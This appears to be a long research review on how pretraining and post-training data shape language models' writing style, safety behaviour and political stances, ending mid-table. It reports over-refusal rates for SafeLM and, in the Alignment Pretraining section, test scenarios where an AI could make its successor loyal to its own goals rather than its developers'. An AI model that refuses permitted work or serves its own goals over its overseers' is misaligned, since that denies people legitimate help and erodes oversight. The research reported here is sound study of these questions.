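The differences from human writing were largest in instruction-tuned models. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), which summarises the study, Llama's base models imitated human text better than their tuned versions. A classifier distinguished between human writers and six models with 66% accuracy, compared with about 14% for random guessing.

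Milička and colleagues measured how far each model's continuation of a human text differed from the human continuation on all six of Biber's dimensions. Their baseline was the difference between the opening and the remainder of the human texts. The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, differed from the human continuations by about as much as the two human parts differed from each other. Davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, also did well. Its success can't be due to imitating chatbots, because it predates the practice of training on other models' output.

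The tuned Llama 3.1 did much worse on some texts, which clustered around −30 on the first dimension, about twice as far towards the informational end as Biber's academic prose. Milička and colleagues describe these texts as complete failures. They are individual texts rather than averages, so they don't show the model's typical score, but they show that a tuned model can score further towards the informational end than any kind of human writing on Biber's chart.

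The base models received only the human text, while the tuned models also received an instruction to continue it for at least 5,000 words. This weakens the comparison, because instructions alone can change style. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt used in ChatGPT, it wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short prompt. Some of the apparent effect of post-training may therefore come from telling the model that it is ChatGPT.

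The grammatical pattern still appears in the test by Nieth and colleagues, which gave tuned models no human opening to continue. Every model used more nominalisations and participle clauses than human writers in all five registers, except the two Qwen models in creative writing. In conversation, every model was less involved than people are. The models also varied less than human writers in four of the five registers. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) also found less variation between registers in ChatGPT's writing.

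Nieth and colleagues suggest that more instruction tuning moves a model further from human style. Apertus 70B, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human writers than Llama 3.3 70B, tuned on more than 10 million, in every register except conversation. This is weak evidence because it compares only two models, and their pretraining data also differed. The Qwen models are more informative about upweighting generated text. They were pretrained partly on synthetic data but were among the closest to human writing, so synthetic pretraining text doesn't necessarily produce the assistant style.

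### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

Vocabulary offers a more specific test of the pretraining explanation. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT-3.5 overused and that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. The words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news text and arXiv abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing. Upweighting Wikipedia would make a model use them less, so it can't explain "delve". Some commentators had blamed raters in Nigeria, so Juzek and Ward also checked whether the words were more common in a regional variety of English, and found no evidence that they were.

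They then gave human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites to two versions of Llama 2 and measured each version's uncertainty about the text.

| Text | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's rewrites | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base model predicted both kinds of abstract almost equally well, while the chat model's uncertainty was 16% lower for ChatGPT's rewrites than for the originals. This suggests that post-training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style. The rewrites also differed in other ways, so Llama had not necessarily moved towards these 21 words in particular.

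*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared word use in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B by having them continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 |

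The paper's largest figure, a rise of more than 8,000% for "nuanced", is less reliable than it looks because it rests on a rate of 0.6 per million in a corpus of 2.3 million words, or one or two uses. But the general pattern is strong. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and used 813 of them more often than the human authors had. The list includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had linked to chatbots.

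#### A preference that is hard to detect

Juzek and Ward tested whether human raters prefer such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants chose between pairs of abstracts written by the tuned Llama, one containing more of the overused words than the other. After exclusions, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the abstract with more of them.

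The paper calls this preference highly significant, but its main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. The paper also reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between items. Its significant result shows only that the preference differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is weak evidence. Abstracts containing "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, lost slightly more often than they won.

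A small preference could still matter, since preference training can amplify it. But the tuned Llama was also trained on example answers, and if other chatbots wrote those answers, it could have picked up "nuanced" from them even if no rater liked the word. Juzek and Ward considered this unlikely because they knew of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse, but their comparison of a base model with a finished one can't rule it out.

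### Habits that differ between developers

Other comparisons suggest that post-training doesn't affect every model's style in the same way. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote essays on ten topics. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words and 28 pieces of Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. The tuned model used no em dashes and 5 pieces of formatting, so post-training reduced two habits that people associate with chatbots. An OpenAI model, by contrast, used 14 em dashes per 1,000 words. The paper attributes this to OpenAI's post-training, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't release the base versions of its recent chat models.

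*Not X, but When* (2026) reports a similar split for a Mandarin construction that contrasts what something is not with what it is. The study gave 1,061 prompts to 12 versions of open models from five families, including base models, models tuned on example answers and two families with preference training. The highest rate among these models was 1.41 uses per 10,000 characters, and ten were below 0.5. The human rate was 0.94, and commercial models ranged from 2.38 to 8.68.

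*Artificial Epanorthosis* attributes a related habit, self-correction for emphasis ("good, indeed excellent"), to human feedback, but acknowledges that it made no comparison with a base model. The Mandarin results suggest that preference training alone is not enough to produce such habits. However, the open models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so their size could also explain why they lack the commercial models' habit.

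Post-training can also make a model's language more conversational. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared how well base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo predicted human text. Tuning made both models worse overall, raising perplexity by more than 4 for Llama 2 and nearly 3 for OLMo, but better at predicting conversational phrases. Assistants' writing thus seems to combine dense, noun-heavy grammar with conversational phrases, and the mix varies by developer.

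### How pretraining could still decide the tone

A base model has already been trained on lessons, help pages and patient answers on forums. Post-training may make the style of one of these sources the default, much as a larger mixture weight would in the odds argument. The evidence above does not show that post-training creates a style from nothing.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this kind of selection for mathematics. They pretrained small models on several sets of worked solutions with recognisable formats, some in code and some in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers regardless of format. Within one pass over the training questions, a model with 150 million parameters was answering almost entirely in one of its pretraining formats.

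Repeating a source could change which format a model used after reinforcement learning. One model was trained on four repetitions of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset. Before reinforcement learning, it used that dataset's format for 62% of its answers and the format of another dataset, TinyGSM, for 28%. Afterwards it used TinyGSM's almost exclusively. With eight repetitions, the model began with a similar split but settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format, even though its answers in that format had been less accurate.

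This is the best evidence here that upweighting can affect style after post-training. The extra repetitions barely changed the base model's default format, and their effect appeared only later. A developer who found no difference in tone between two base models could therefore be wrong to conclude that the mixture didn't matter.

The result may not carry over to tone. A solution in code and one in prose can differ in accuracy, so the reward can favor one, but a friendly explanation and a dry one may be equally correct. The preferred format also changed with model size. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same three datasets as one of the smaller models settled on ordinary language, which had been its least common format at the start.

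#### The same taste at both stages

People who choose pretraining data and people who help train assistants may also favour the same kind of writing. Pages scored higher under FineWeb-Edu's prompt if they were coherent and introduced ideas clearly, and a rater comparing two answers might well use similar criteria. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality.

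Example answers add to this because other models often write them. *SCAR* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's answers often shared a structure, with bullet points and similar transitions, while human answers varied more. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the example answers for the Instruct version of Olmo 3 came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A new assistant can therefore pick up an older one's writing style, whatever its pretraining mixture was. If both stages favour clear explanation, a model pretrained on more textbooks could sound like a textbook for other reasons.

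### Observations that would separate the two accounts

If post-training creates the tone, the same example answers and ratings should produce much the same assistant from any competent base model, whereas if it selects a tone, the result should depend on the base model's pretraining text. The direct test is to give two base models trained on different text the same two kinds of post-training and compare all four results.

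Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used this design to study 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to choose differently when a question mentions survival instead of death. They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on each other's instruction data, with three random seeds per combination. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. This is evidence that the biases come more from pretraining, although the two base models differ in architecture as well as data. The tuning method also adjusted relatively few parameters, which may have increased the base model's influence.

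None of these studies has run the same test on tone. Researchers could train two base models of identical design, one on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu, then tune one copy of each on explanatory answers and another on chatty ones. Scoring the replies to neutral questions on Biber's first dimension would indicate whether tone depends more on the tuning answers or on the pretraining data.

A result in favour of post-training would be inconclusive, because both base models would have been trained on some explanatory prose and could both have learned its register. A stricter test would remove lessons, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer pages from one model's pretraining data, then count how many example answers each model needed to adopt the register. If the filtered model needed no more than the other, post-training would be teaching the register rather than selecting one learned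 in pretraining.

An easier check would be to prompt a base model with the opening of a lesson. If the continuation used participle clauses and typical assistant vocabulary as often as an assistant does, the style was present before instruction tuning. The model would have to predate chatbots, as davinci-002 mostly does, because recent web pages contain chatbot output. For vocabulary, post-training probably exaggerates the style, since the tuned Llama overused the same words relative to both its base model and human authors.

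Researchers could use Olmo 3 to separate the effect of example answers from that of rewards. The 13 versions in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* include models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no example answers or preference training in between. If such a model still explained things like an assistant, post-training examples and preference ratings could not be the reason. The cause could be pretraining, but it could also be the reward, which might favour explanation. Olmo 3's midtraining also included AI-written questions and answers, so even its base model has already been trained on some assistant-like text.

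## Safety Pretraining: rewriting harmful text as lessons

In most of the cases so far, developers gave educational text more weight to raise benchmark scores, and any change in a model's moral behaviour was a by-product. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) set out to change that behaviour. They used language models to turn harmful web pages into lessons, refusals and moral advice, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM on the result. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer fell from 38.8% to 8.4% (the paper's introduction gives 8.3%).

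### How harmful pages became lessons

The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, Cosmopedia's generated textbooks, and collections of mathematics and programming questions. The comparison model trained on this text unchanged, so it too learned largely from educational writing.

To find harmful pages, the team had GPT-4o-mini rate about 10,000 samples from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and trained a small classifier on the ratings. Qwen 2.5 7B also scored the pages, and the team used the higher of the two scores. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. The scale is already strict, since mild swearing scores 1 and a brief mention of political or religious beliefs can score 2.

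Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote pages for middle-school students, producing over 100 billion tokens. The formats included textbook chapters, podcasts, teachers' scripts and conversations between friends. Every sentence had to be safe when read on its own, and the model had to explain why each sensitive idea was sensitive. Early prompts asked for summaries, which lost too many facts, and scripts that a teacher could read to children with "malleable minds" kept more of them.

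One original page was the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims were still hanging, a third lay on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees. The parent calls lynching "a very painful part of our history" and connects it with racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

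The paper's excerpt of this conversation adds a moral judgement but leaves out Duluth, the date and the souvenir trade. The souvenirs are arguably the strongest evidence of how widely people accepted lynching, so without them the rewrite loses some of the caption's moral force. Unlike Wikipedia-style rewriting, which mostly changed a writer's voice, this method requires the rewriter to make a moral judgement.

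The most harmful pages, with scores of 4 or 5, became dialogues in which a user makes a harmful request and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. Llama then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles resembling pages on an ethics website. It was prompted to use headings, write in the third person and focus on the principle instead of the request. The articles are similar in style to an ethics textbook, but their reasoning comes from refusals that a language model had already written.

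Finally, the team inserted a warning tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages. A model trained on these passages learns to predict the tag when text turns harmful. A decoding method called SafeBeam follows several possible continuations at once and, at each step, uses these predictions to drop the half most likely to lead to the tag.

### Results before and after harmless fine-tuning

Immediately after pretraining, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model 11%. Maini and colleagues report that the rate was near zero for all models after instruction tuning, which included some refusal examples.

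Fine-tuning the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, brought the difference back. The problems are harmless, but training on them can weaken a model's refusals. The standard model's rate rose to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's stayed at about 8%. The paper says the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, which implies it was about 10% before, so "near zero" slightly understates it.

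The main comparison is therefore between models whose later safety training has partly worn off. That makes it relevant to open models, which other people will fine-tune. A company that controls all later training might gain much less from safety pretraining.

General ability changed little. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 42.8% for the model trained on unmodified text and 42.9% for the model trained on rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. But these models scored only 27% to 29% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, so MMLU could hardly show a loss of knowledge.

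The evidence on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, although their introduction mentions a modest loss. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 14% to 17% for their own models of the same size. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, the rate fell to 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. Much of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from SafeLM's post-training rather than from the lessons.

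### How much the lessons add

Maini and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training.

| Training text | Attack success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unmodified | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral-education articles added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
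| Tags added | about 8% | about −12 |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Rewritten pages and moral-education articles together account for about 15 points of the 36-point gap between the filtered model and the final one. Safety Pretraining credits moral education with the largest gain, but its own figures show the smallest of the four gains. The order in which the data was added may have affected this, because the articles retell refusals already in the model's training data.

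No run used tags without lessons, so we don't know how much the lessons add to the tags. Tags were much less effective when the team introduced them only in instruction tuning, where about 30% of attacks succeeded.

The 10-point gain from rewriting also combines two effects. Removing harmful pages raised attack success by 5.0 points, so some of the gain may come from putting their subjects back into the training data. The model trained with rewritten pages was 5.2 points better than the one trained with unmodified pages, which is a fairer estimate of the effect of rewriting. This estimate is still rough, because the unmodified text also included the most harmful pages.

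The experiment also can't show that moral commentary was responsible for those 5.2 points, because Llama's rewrites were cleaner than the originals and often took the form of conversations. A comparison with the same pages rewritten in a neutral encyclopedic style would have separated the effect of the commentary from that of these other changes.

### When to introduce the lessons

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data and model size but varied when the safety interventions began. They introduced the rewritten pages and refusals to three models after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, using only safe pages until then. They trained a fourth model on only safe pages throughout.

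With ordinary decoding, the base models that first saw the new data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, and the one that never saw it was the least safe. After mathematics training, starting at 20% worked best. SafeBeam gave the best results in these tests when the tags were present from the beginning, presumably because the model had longer to learn what they meant.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that starting later also means training on less of the new data. They point out that more data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. They suggest that a model needs general knowledge of language before it can absorb safety lessons, but this is only a hypothesis.

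Including the lessons from the start of training seemed to help with facts. The model trained this way scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 6.0% for the one trained without them. Maini and colleagues had seen no such benefit when they added rewritten pages to safe ones, which changed the score from 34.6% to 33.0%.

Sam and colleagues remark in their literature review that filtering for educational content, as in phi-1 and FineWeb-Edu, is also associated with lower toxicity, but they did not test this. Maini and colleagues' standard base model had the 44% rate despite being trained on FineWeb-Edu and synthetic textbooks. Without a matching model trained on ordinary web pages, it isn't clear whether the educational text helped at all, but it plainly was not enough.

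### Text about AI that behaves well

Upweighting text about a particular subject can also influence a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. They added generated documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well or badly. These documents took many forms, including textbook chapters, news articles and science fiction.

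The test has 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant a well-behaved and a misbehaving option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the team held back the rest. The table shows how often base models chose the misbehaving option.

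| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the rate on the matching questions was 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the model pretrained with documents about well-behaved AI. The effect of pretraining therefore persisted after fairly standard training on example answers and preferences. Adding these documents lowered average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

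The held-back questions make memorisation an unlikely explanation. But the documents and questions both came from writing about AI safety, and choosing between two given options is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. A base model may also choose the good option because it has learned that AI assistants in documents usually do. Tice and colleagues consider this a useful starting point for post-training, and acknowledge that their test measures tendencies rather than what a model would actually do.

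The documents varied widely in form, so the result does not depend on an educational style. It suggests that a small amount of text on the right subject can have a large effect, at least on questions about that subject. Safety Pretraining changed subject and style together, which makes its results harder to interpret.

Timing mattered little in this test. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Minder and colleagues found a larger benefit from starting early when they inserted short first-person moral reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents. Their 3-billion-parameter models ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values when the reflections were present from the start. Models given reflections only at the end ranked learning and creativity highest, as did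 models trained without them.

### Why cleaner text is not always safer

Tice and colleagues found that, after post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose the bad option less often than the unfiltered model did. This result is hard to explain as simple imitation. They suggest that post-training can correct a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to recognise it.

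Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, had tested this idea with toxic language. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the text. Then they tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows the average toxicity of text the models wrote in response to ToxiGen prompts, rated from 0 to 100 by an automatic classifier.

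| Method of reducing toxicity | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic at first but less toxic after each of these treatments. Li and colleagues argue that it had formed a more distinct internal concept of toxicity, so steering could suppress toxicity without disturbing much else. In support, simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with the most 4chan text. Beyond 10%, additional 4chan text made steering less effective.

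This supports the view that a model needs some knowledge of harmful text to avoid producing it. It also weakens the case for turning that text into lessons, because raw forum posts brought a benefit without any moral commentary. But the benefit depends on later treatment, and without it the base model is just more toxic.

Earlier work had shown that filtering for quality differs from filtering for toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile. Their quality filter, much like GPT-3's, favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The table shows changes relative to unfiltered C4.

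| Filter | Share of text kept | Question answering | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, mild | 91% | +2.5% | +7.3% |
| Quality, moderate | 73% | +1.2% | +11.1% |
| Toxicity, moderate | 76% | −2.0% | −35.0% |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −2.7% | −52.1% |

The quality filter raised question-answering scores and toxic generation, and the toxicity filter lowered both. Toxicity filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation.

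The evidence that quality filtering increases toxicity is weaker than the evidence that toxicity filtering decreases it. Much of the measured increase comes from one test of biased completions, on which the unfiltered model scores 3.4 in one of the paper's tables and 3.9 in another. Using the second table's figures as the baseline reduces the increase from 11.1% to about 6%. Removing the highest-quality pages also increased toxic generation, so a page's quality score is a poor predictor of its effect on toxicity.

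Toxic generation rose by 4.2% when Longpre and colleagues removed Wikipedia from The Pile and fell by 6.2% when they removed books. Books are well edited, but they contain more profanity and sexual content than the other sources. These are small differences between individual models, but they are a reason not to expect every source that developers call high quality to have the same moral effect.

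### Values or a lecturing manner

A model trained on SafeLM's lessons could learn that lynching was wrong, or it could learn to follow any mention of violence with a warning and a kind word, as the rewriting prompts required. Attack success can't distinguish between these outcomes. The automatic judge that Maini and colleagues used counts only clear instances of the harmful behaviour, excluding vague, very short or benign responses. A thoughtful refusal, a sermon on honesty and an incoherent paragraph would all count as safe responses to a request for a fraudulent email.

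The over-refusal test doesn't measure lecturing either. Its judge records whether the model tried to help, so an answer that ends with three sentences of moral advice could still count as helpful. None of these measurements shows how often SafeLM moralises when answering ordinary questions, or what positions it takes on contested moral questions. This matters because the safety scale treats even brief mentions of politics and religion as slightly unsafe, so a model could learn from the rewrites that such subjects always need a warning.

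Minder and colleagues came closer to measuring values separately from refusals. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an assistant, and tested whether models chose answers that complied with it. SafeLM scored lowest in their comparison of small models despite its low attack success rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SafeLM, which never trained on that constitution, but it shows that a model can resist harmful requests well and still be worse than others at following a set of values. When the researchers disabled refusals by removing the internal direction associated with them, models trained with reflections from the start lost their resistance to attacks but still followed the constitution better than the others.

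Their experiments also suggest that the grammatical person of moral text matters. At 1.7 billion parameters, first-person reflections improved how well the model followed its constitution, while third-person reflections made little difference. SafeLM's moral-education articles are written in the third person, like an encyclopedia. If the finding carries over, such articles may teach a model about ethics without leading it to adopt the principles as its own.

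Training can also change what a model does without changing the principles it states. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. In later tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%, but in conversation the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often.

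That experiment used a fictional task and mostly one training run per condition, so the exact figures may not carry over to real moral questions. Research is also divided on whether the effects of such training last. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic work in which training on documents about a constitution still improved behaviour after reinforcement learning, and OpenAI work in which similar effects tended to disappear during reasoning training.

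## Political and moral stances traced to pretraining data

SafeLM's developers deliberately added moral lessons to its training text. Ordinary news, books and web pages also contain moral and political positions, and since 2020 several studies have tried to trace these positions from training text to models.

### Two early experiments

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, measured moral attitudes in a model that doesn't write text at all. The Universal Sentence Encoder turns a sentence into a list of 512 numbers, and sentences with related meanings get similar lists. The researchers gave it a question such as "Should I kill people?" with two possible answers, and calculated

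*moral score = similarity of "Yes, you should" to the question − similarity of "No, you should not" to the question*

Each action's score is an average over ten forms of question, including "Is it okay to ...?" and "Is it polite to ...?". In the original encoder, "kill time" scored 0.009 and "kill people" scored −0.047.

They then trained the encoder further on seven collections of text: Reuters news from three periods, books from three periods, and a set that combined four religious texts with the constitutions of 193 countries. The table shows how some actions ranked after training on four of these collections. Rank 1 is the most approved, and the ranks go down to at least 125.

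| Action | News, 2008–09 | Religious texts and constitutions | Books, 1700–1799 | Books, 1800–1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a good parent | 9 | 31 | 75 | 3 |
| Go to church | 27 | 11 | 73 | 57 |
| Be moral | 53 | 121 | 32 | 113 |
| Kill people | 84 | 67 | 98 | 122 |
| Divorce my wife | 125 | 96 | 28 | 123 |

Some of these results make sense. Going to church, for example, ranked higher after training on the religious collection than on any other. But after the same training, "be moral" ranked far below "kill people", and "travel to Germany" ranked second, although the collection never mentions travelling to Germany. After training on books from 1510 to 1699, torturing a friend was among the five most approved actions.

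The score is also easy to manipulate. "Harm people" scored −0.058, but adding seven flattering adjectives before "people" raised the score to 0.019. The collections range in size from 107,000 sentences of 1987 news to 231 million sentences from 19th-century books. The experiment shows that further training changes a model's moral associations, but it is weak evidence of which values a model learns from any particular source.

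Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used better-matched text. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning writing from news outlets and from Reddit, making six collections of similar size, and trained two existing models further on each one. They measured the effect with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Negative scores are liberal or left-wing. RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, completed the sentence "I ... with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to words of agreement and disagreement.

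Training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit posts moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, though generally in the expected direction. On average, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 and news changed it by 0.64, but news had more effect on the economic score (0.90, compared with 0.61 for Reddit text). Feng and colleagues suspect this is because news often covers the economy, while political discussion on social media concentrates on social issues. The subject of the text may therefore have mattered more than how edited it was.

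The researchers had removed hateful posts before training, so a toxicity filter would not have prevented these shifts. Training on more text or making more passes over it did not push RoBERTa to the extremes of the scale. Upweighting a partisan source by repeating it many times therefore does not seem to keep moving a model in the same direction.

The shifts had some effect on hate speech detection. When Feng and colleagues trained the models for this task, the one previously trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 on posts attacking Black people, and the one previously trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On posts attacking white people, the left-leaning model scored 85.1 and the right-leaning model scored 86.9.

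Feng and colleagues also compared 14 existing models and found BERT and its relatives more socially conservative than the GPT models. They suggest books could be the cause, because older books tend to be less liberal than the modern web. If that were right, upweighting books would make a model more conservative. But the books in BERT's training text were mostly recent self-published fiction, and Wikipedia supplied about three-quarters of the words. The models also differ in design, and preference training may have influenced the later GPT models, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

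### Political text in three families of models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined models' training text directly and compared it with the models' outputs. They studied three families of open models that share little or no training text: Pythia, trained on The Pile; Falcon2, trained on RefinedWeb; and Olmo 3.

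They took a random sample of 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, Dolma 3, and 200,000 from most of the other datasets. They used all of the preference data because it was small enough. They left out collections of code and mathematics and discarded non-English text.

Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as leaning left or right, the document got that label. If the models gave opposite leanings, it got Gemma's label. "Neutral" covers recipes and physics lessons as well as balanced or centrist writing about politics.

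| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Instruction data | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

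Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifier missed a larger share of left-leaning text. On news articles that experts had labelled, it found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a smaller set of documents from training data, it found 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. The classifier's prompt defined left and right by American party language, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", which may work less well for politics elsewhere.

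As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from well-known American news outlets and found that 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets, depending on the dataset. The check is weaker than it appears, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left. It also isn't fully independent of the classifier, because they counted only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right.

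#### Did more selective data contain less politics?

Olmo 3's midtraining mixture is more selective than its pretraining mixture, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how curation affects political content. About 6.0% of the pretraining documents had a political leaning, compared with 4.9% of the midtraining documents. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents also fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.66.

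But the difference is reversed for the previous version, OLMo 2, according to the study's appendix. Political documents rose from 5.8% of the pretraining sample to 7.0% of the midtraining sample, and the ratio rose from about 2.8 to 3.1. Being selective evidently doesn't always affect political content in the same way.

A filter that favours some subjects over others could change the political balance of a dataset without assessing anyone's argument. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones about markets, taxation, Christianity and gun laws. FineWeb-Edu's filter favours history and politics over business and finance, though nobody seems to have measured whether this changes the dataset's political balance.

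The post-training data differ much more from the pretraining data than the two Olmo 3 stages do from each other. They contain less than half as much political text as the average pretraining set, but their political text is far more one-sided.

#### Stances on eight issues

A left-leaning document may say nothing about taxes or immigration, so the researchers also measured stances on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each document supported or opposed each policy, and they calculated

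*stance of a dataset = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)*

The Pile sample, for example, had 1,061 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 313 against, which gives a stance of 0.54. The table shows the same calculation for all eight issues in two of the datasets.

| Policy | The Pile | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.54 | 0.59 |
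| Liberal society (civil rights, minority protections) | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | −0.16 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | −0.47 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | −0.47 | −0.49 |

To measure the models, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negation and a reversal, and combined these with 12 instructions. Each combination ran 30 times, for 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of a model on a policy is

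*stance of a model = average of (direction of the statement × the model's answer)*

The direction is 1 if agreeing supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. The answer ranges from −1 for consistent disagreement to 1 for consistent agreement, so a model whose answers change with the wording scores near 0. This is a much more careful test than running the Political Compass test once.

The models' outputs mostly favoured environmental protection, welfare, civil rights and an open foreign policy, and opposed free-market policies, spending cuts and restrictions on migration. The correlation between the stances in a model's outputs and those in its training data averaged 0.88 across the eight issues.

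| Model | Dataset | Correlation |
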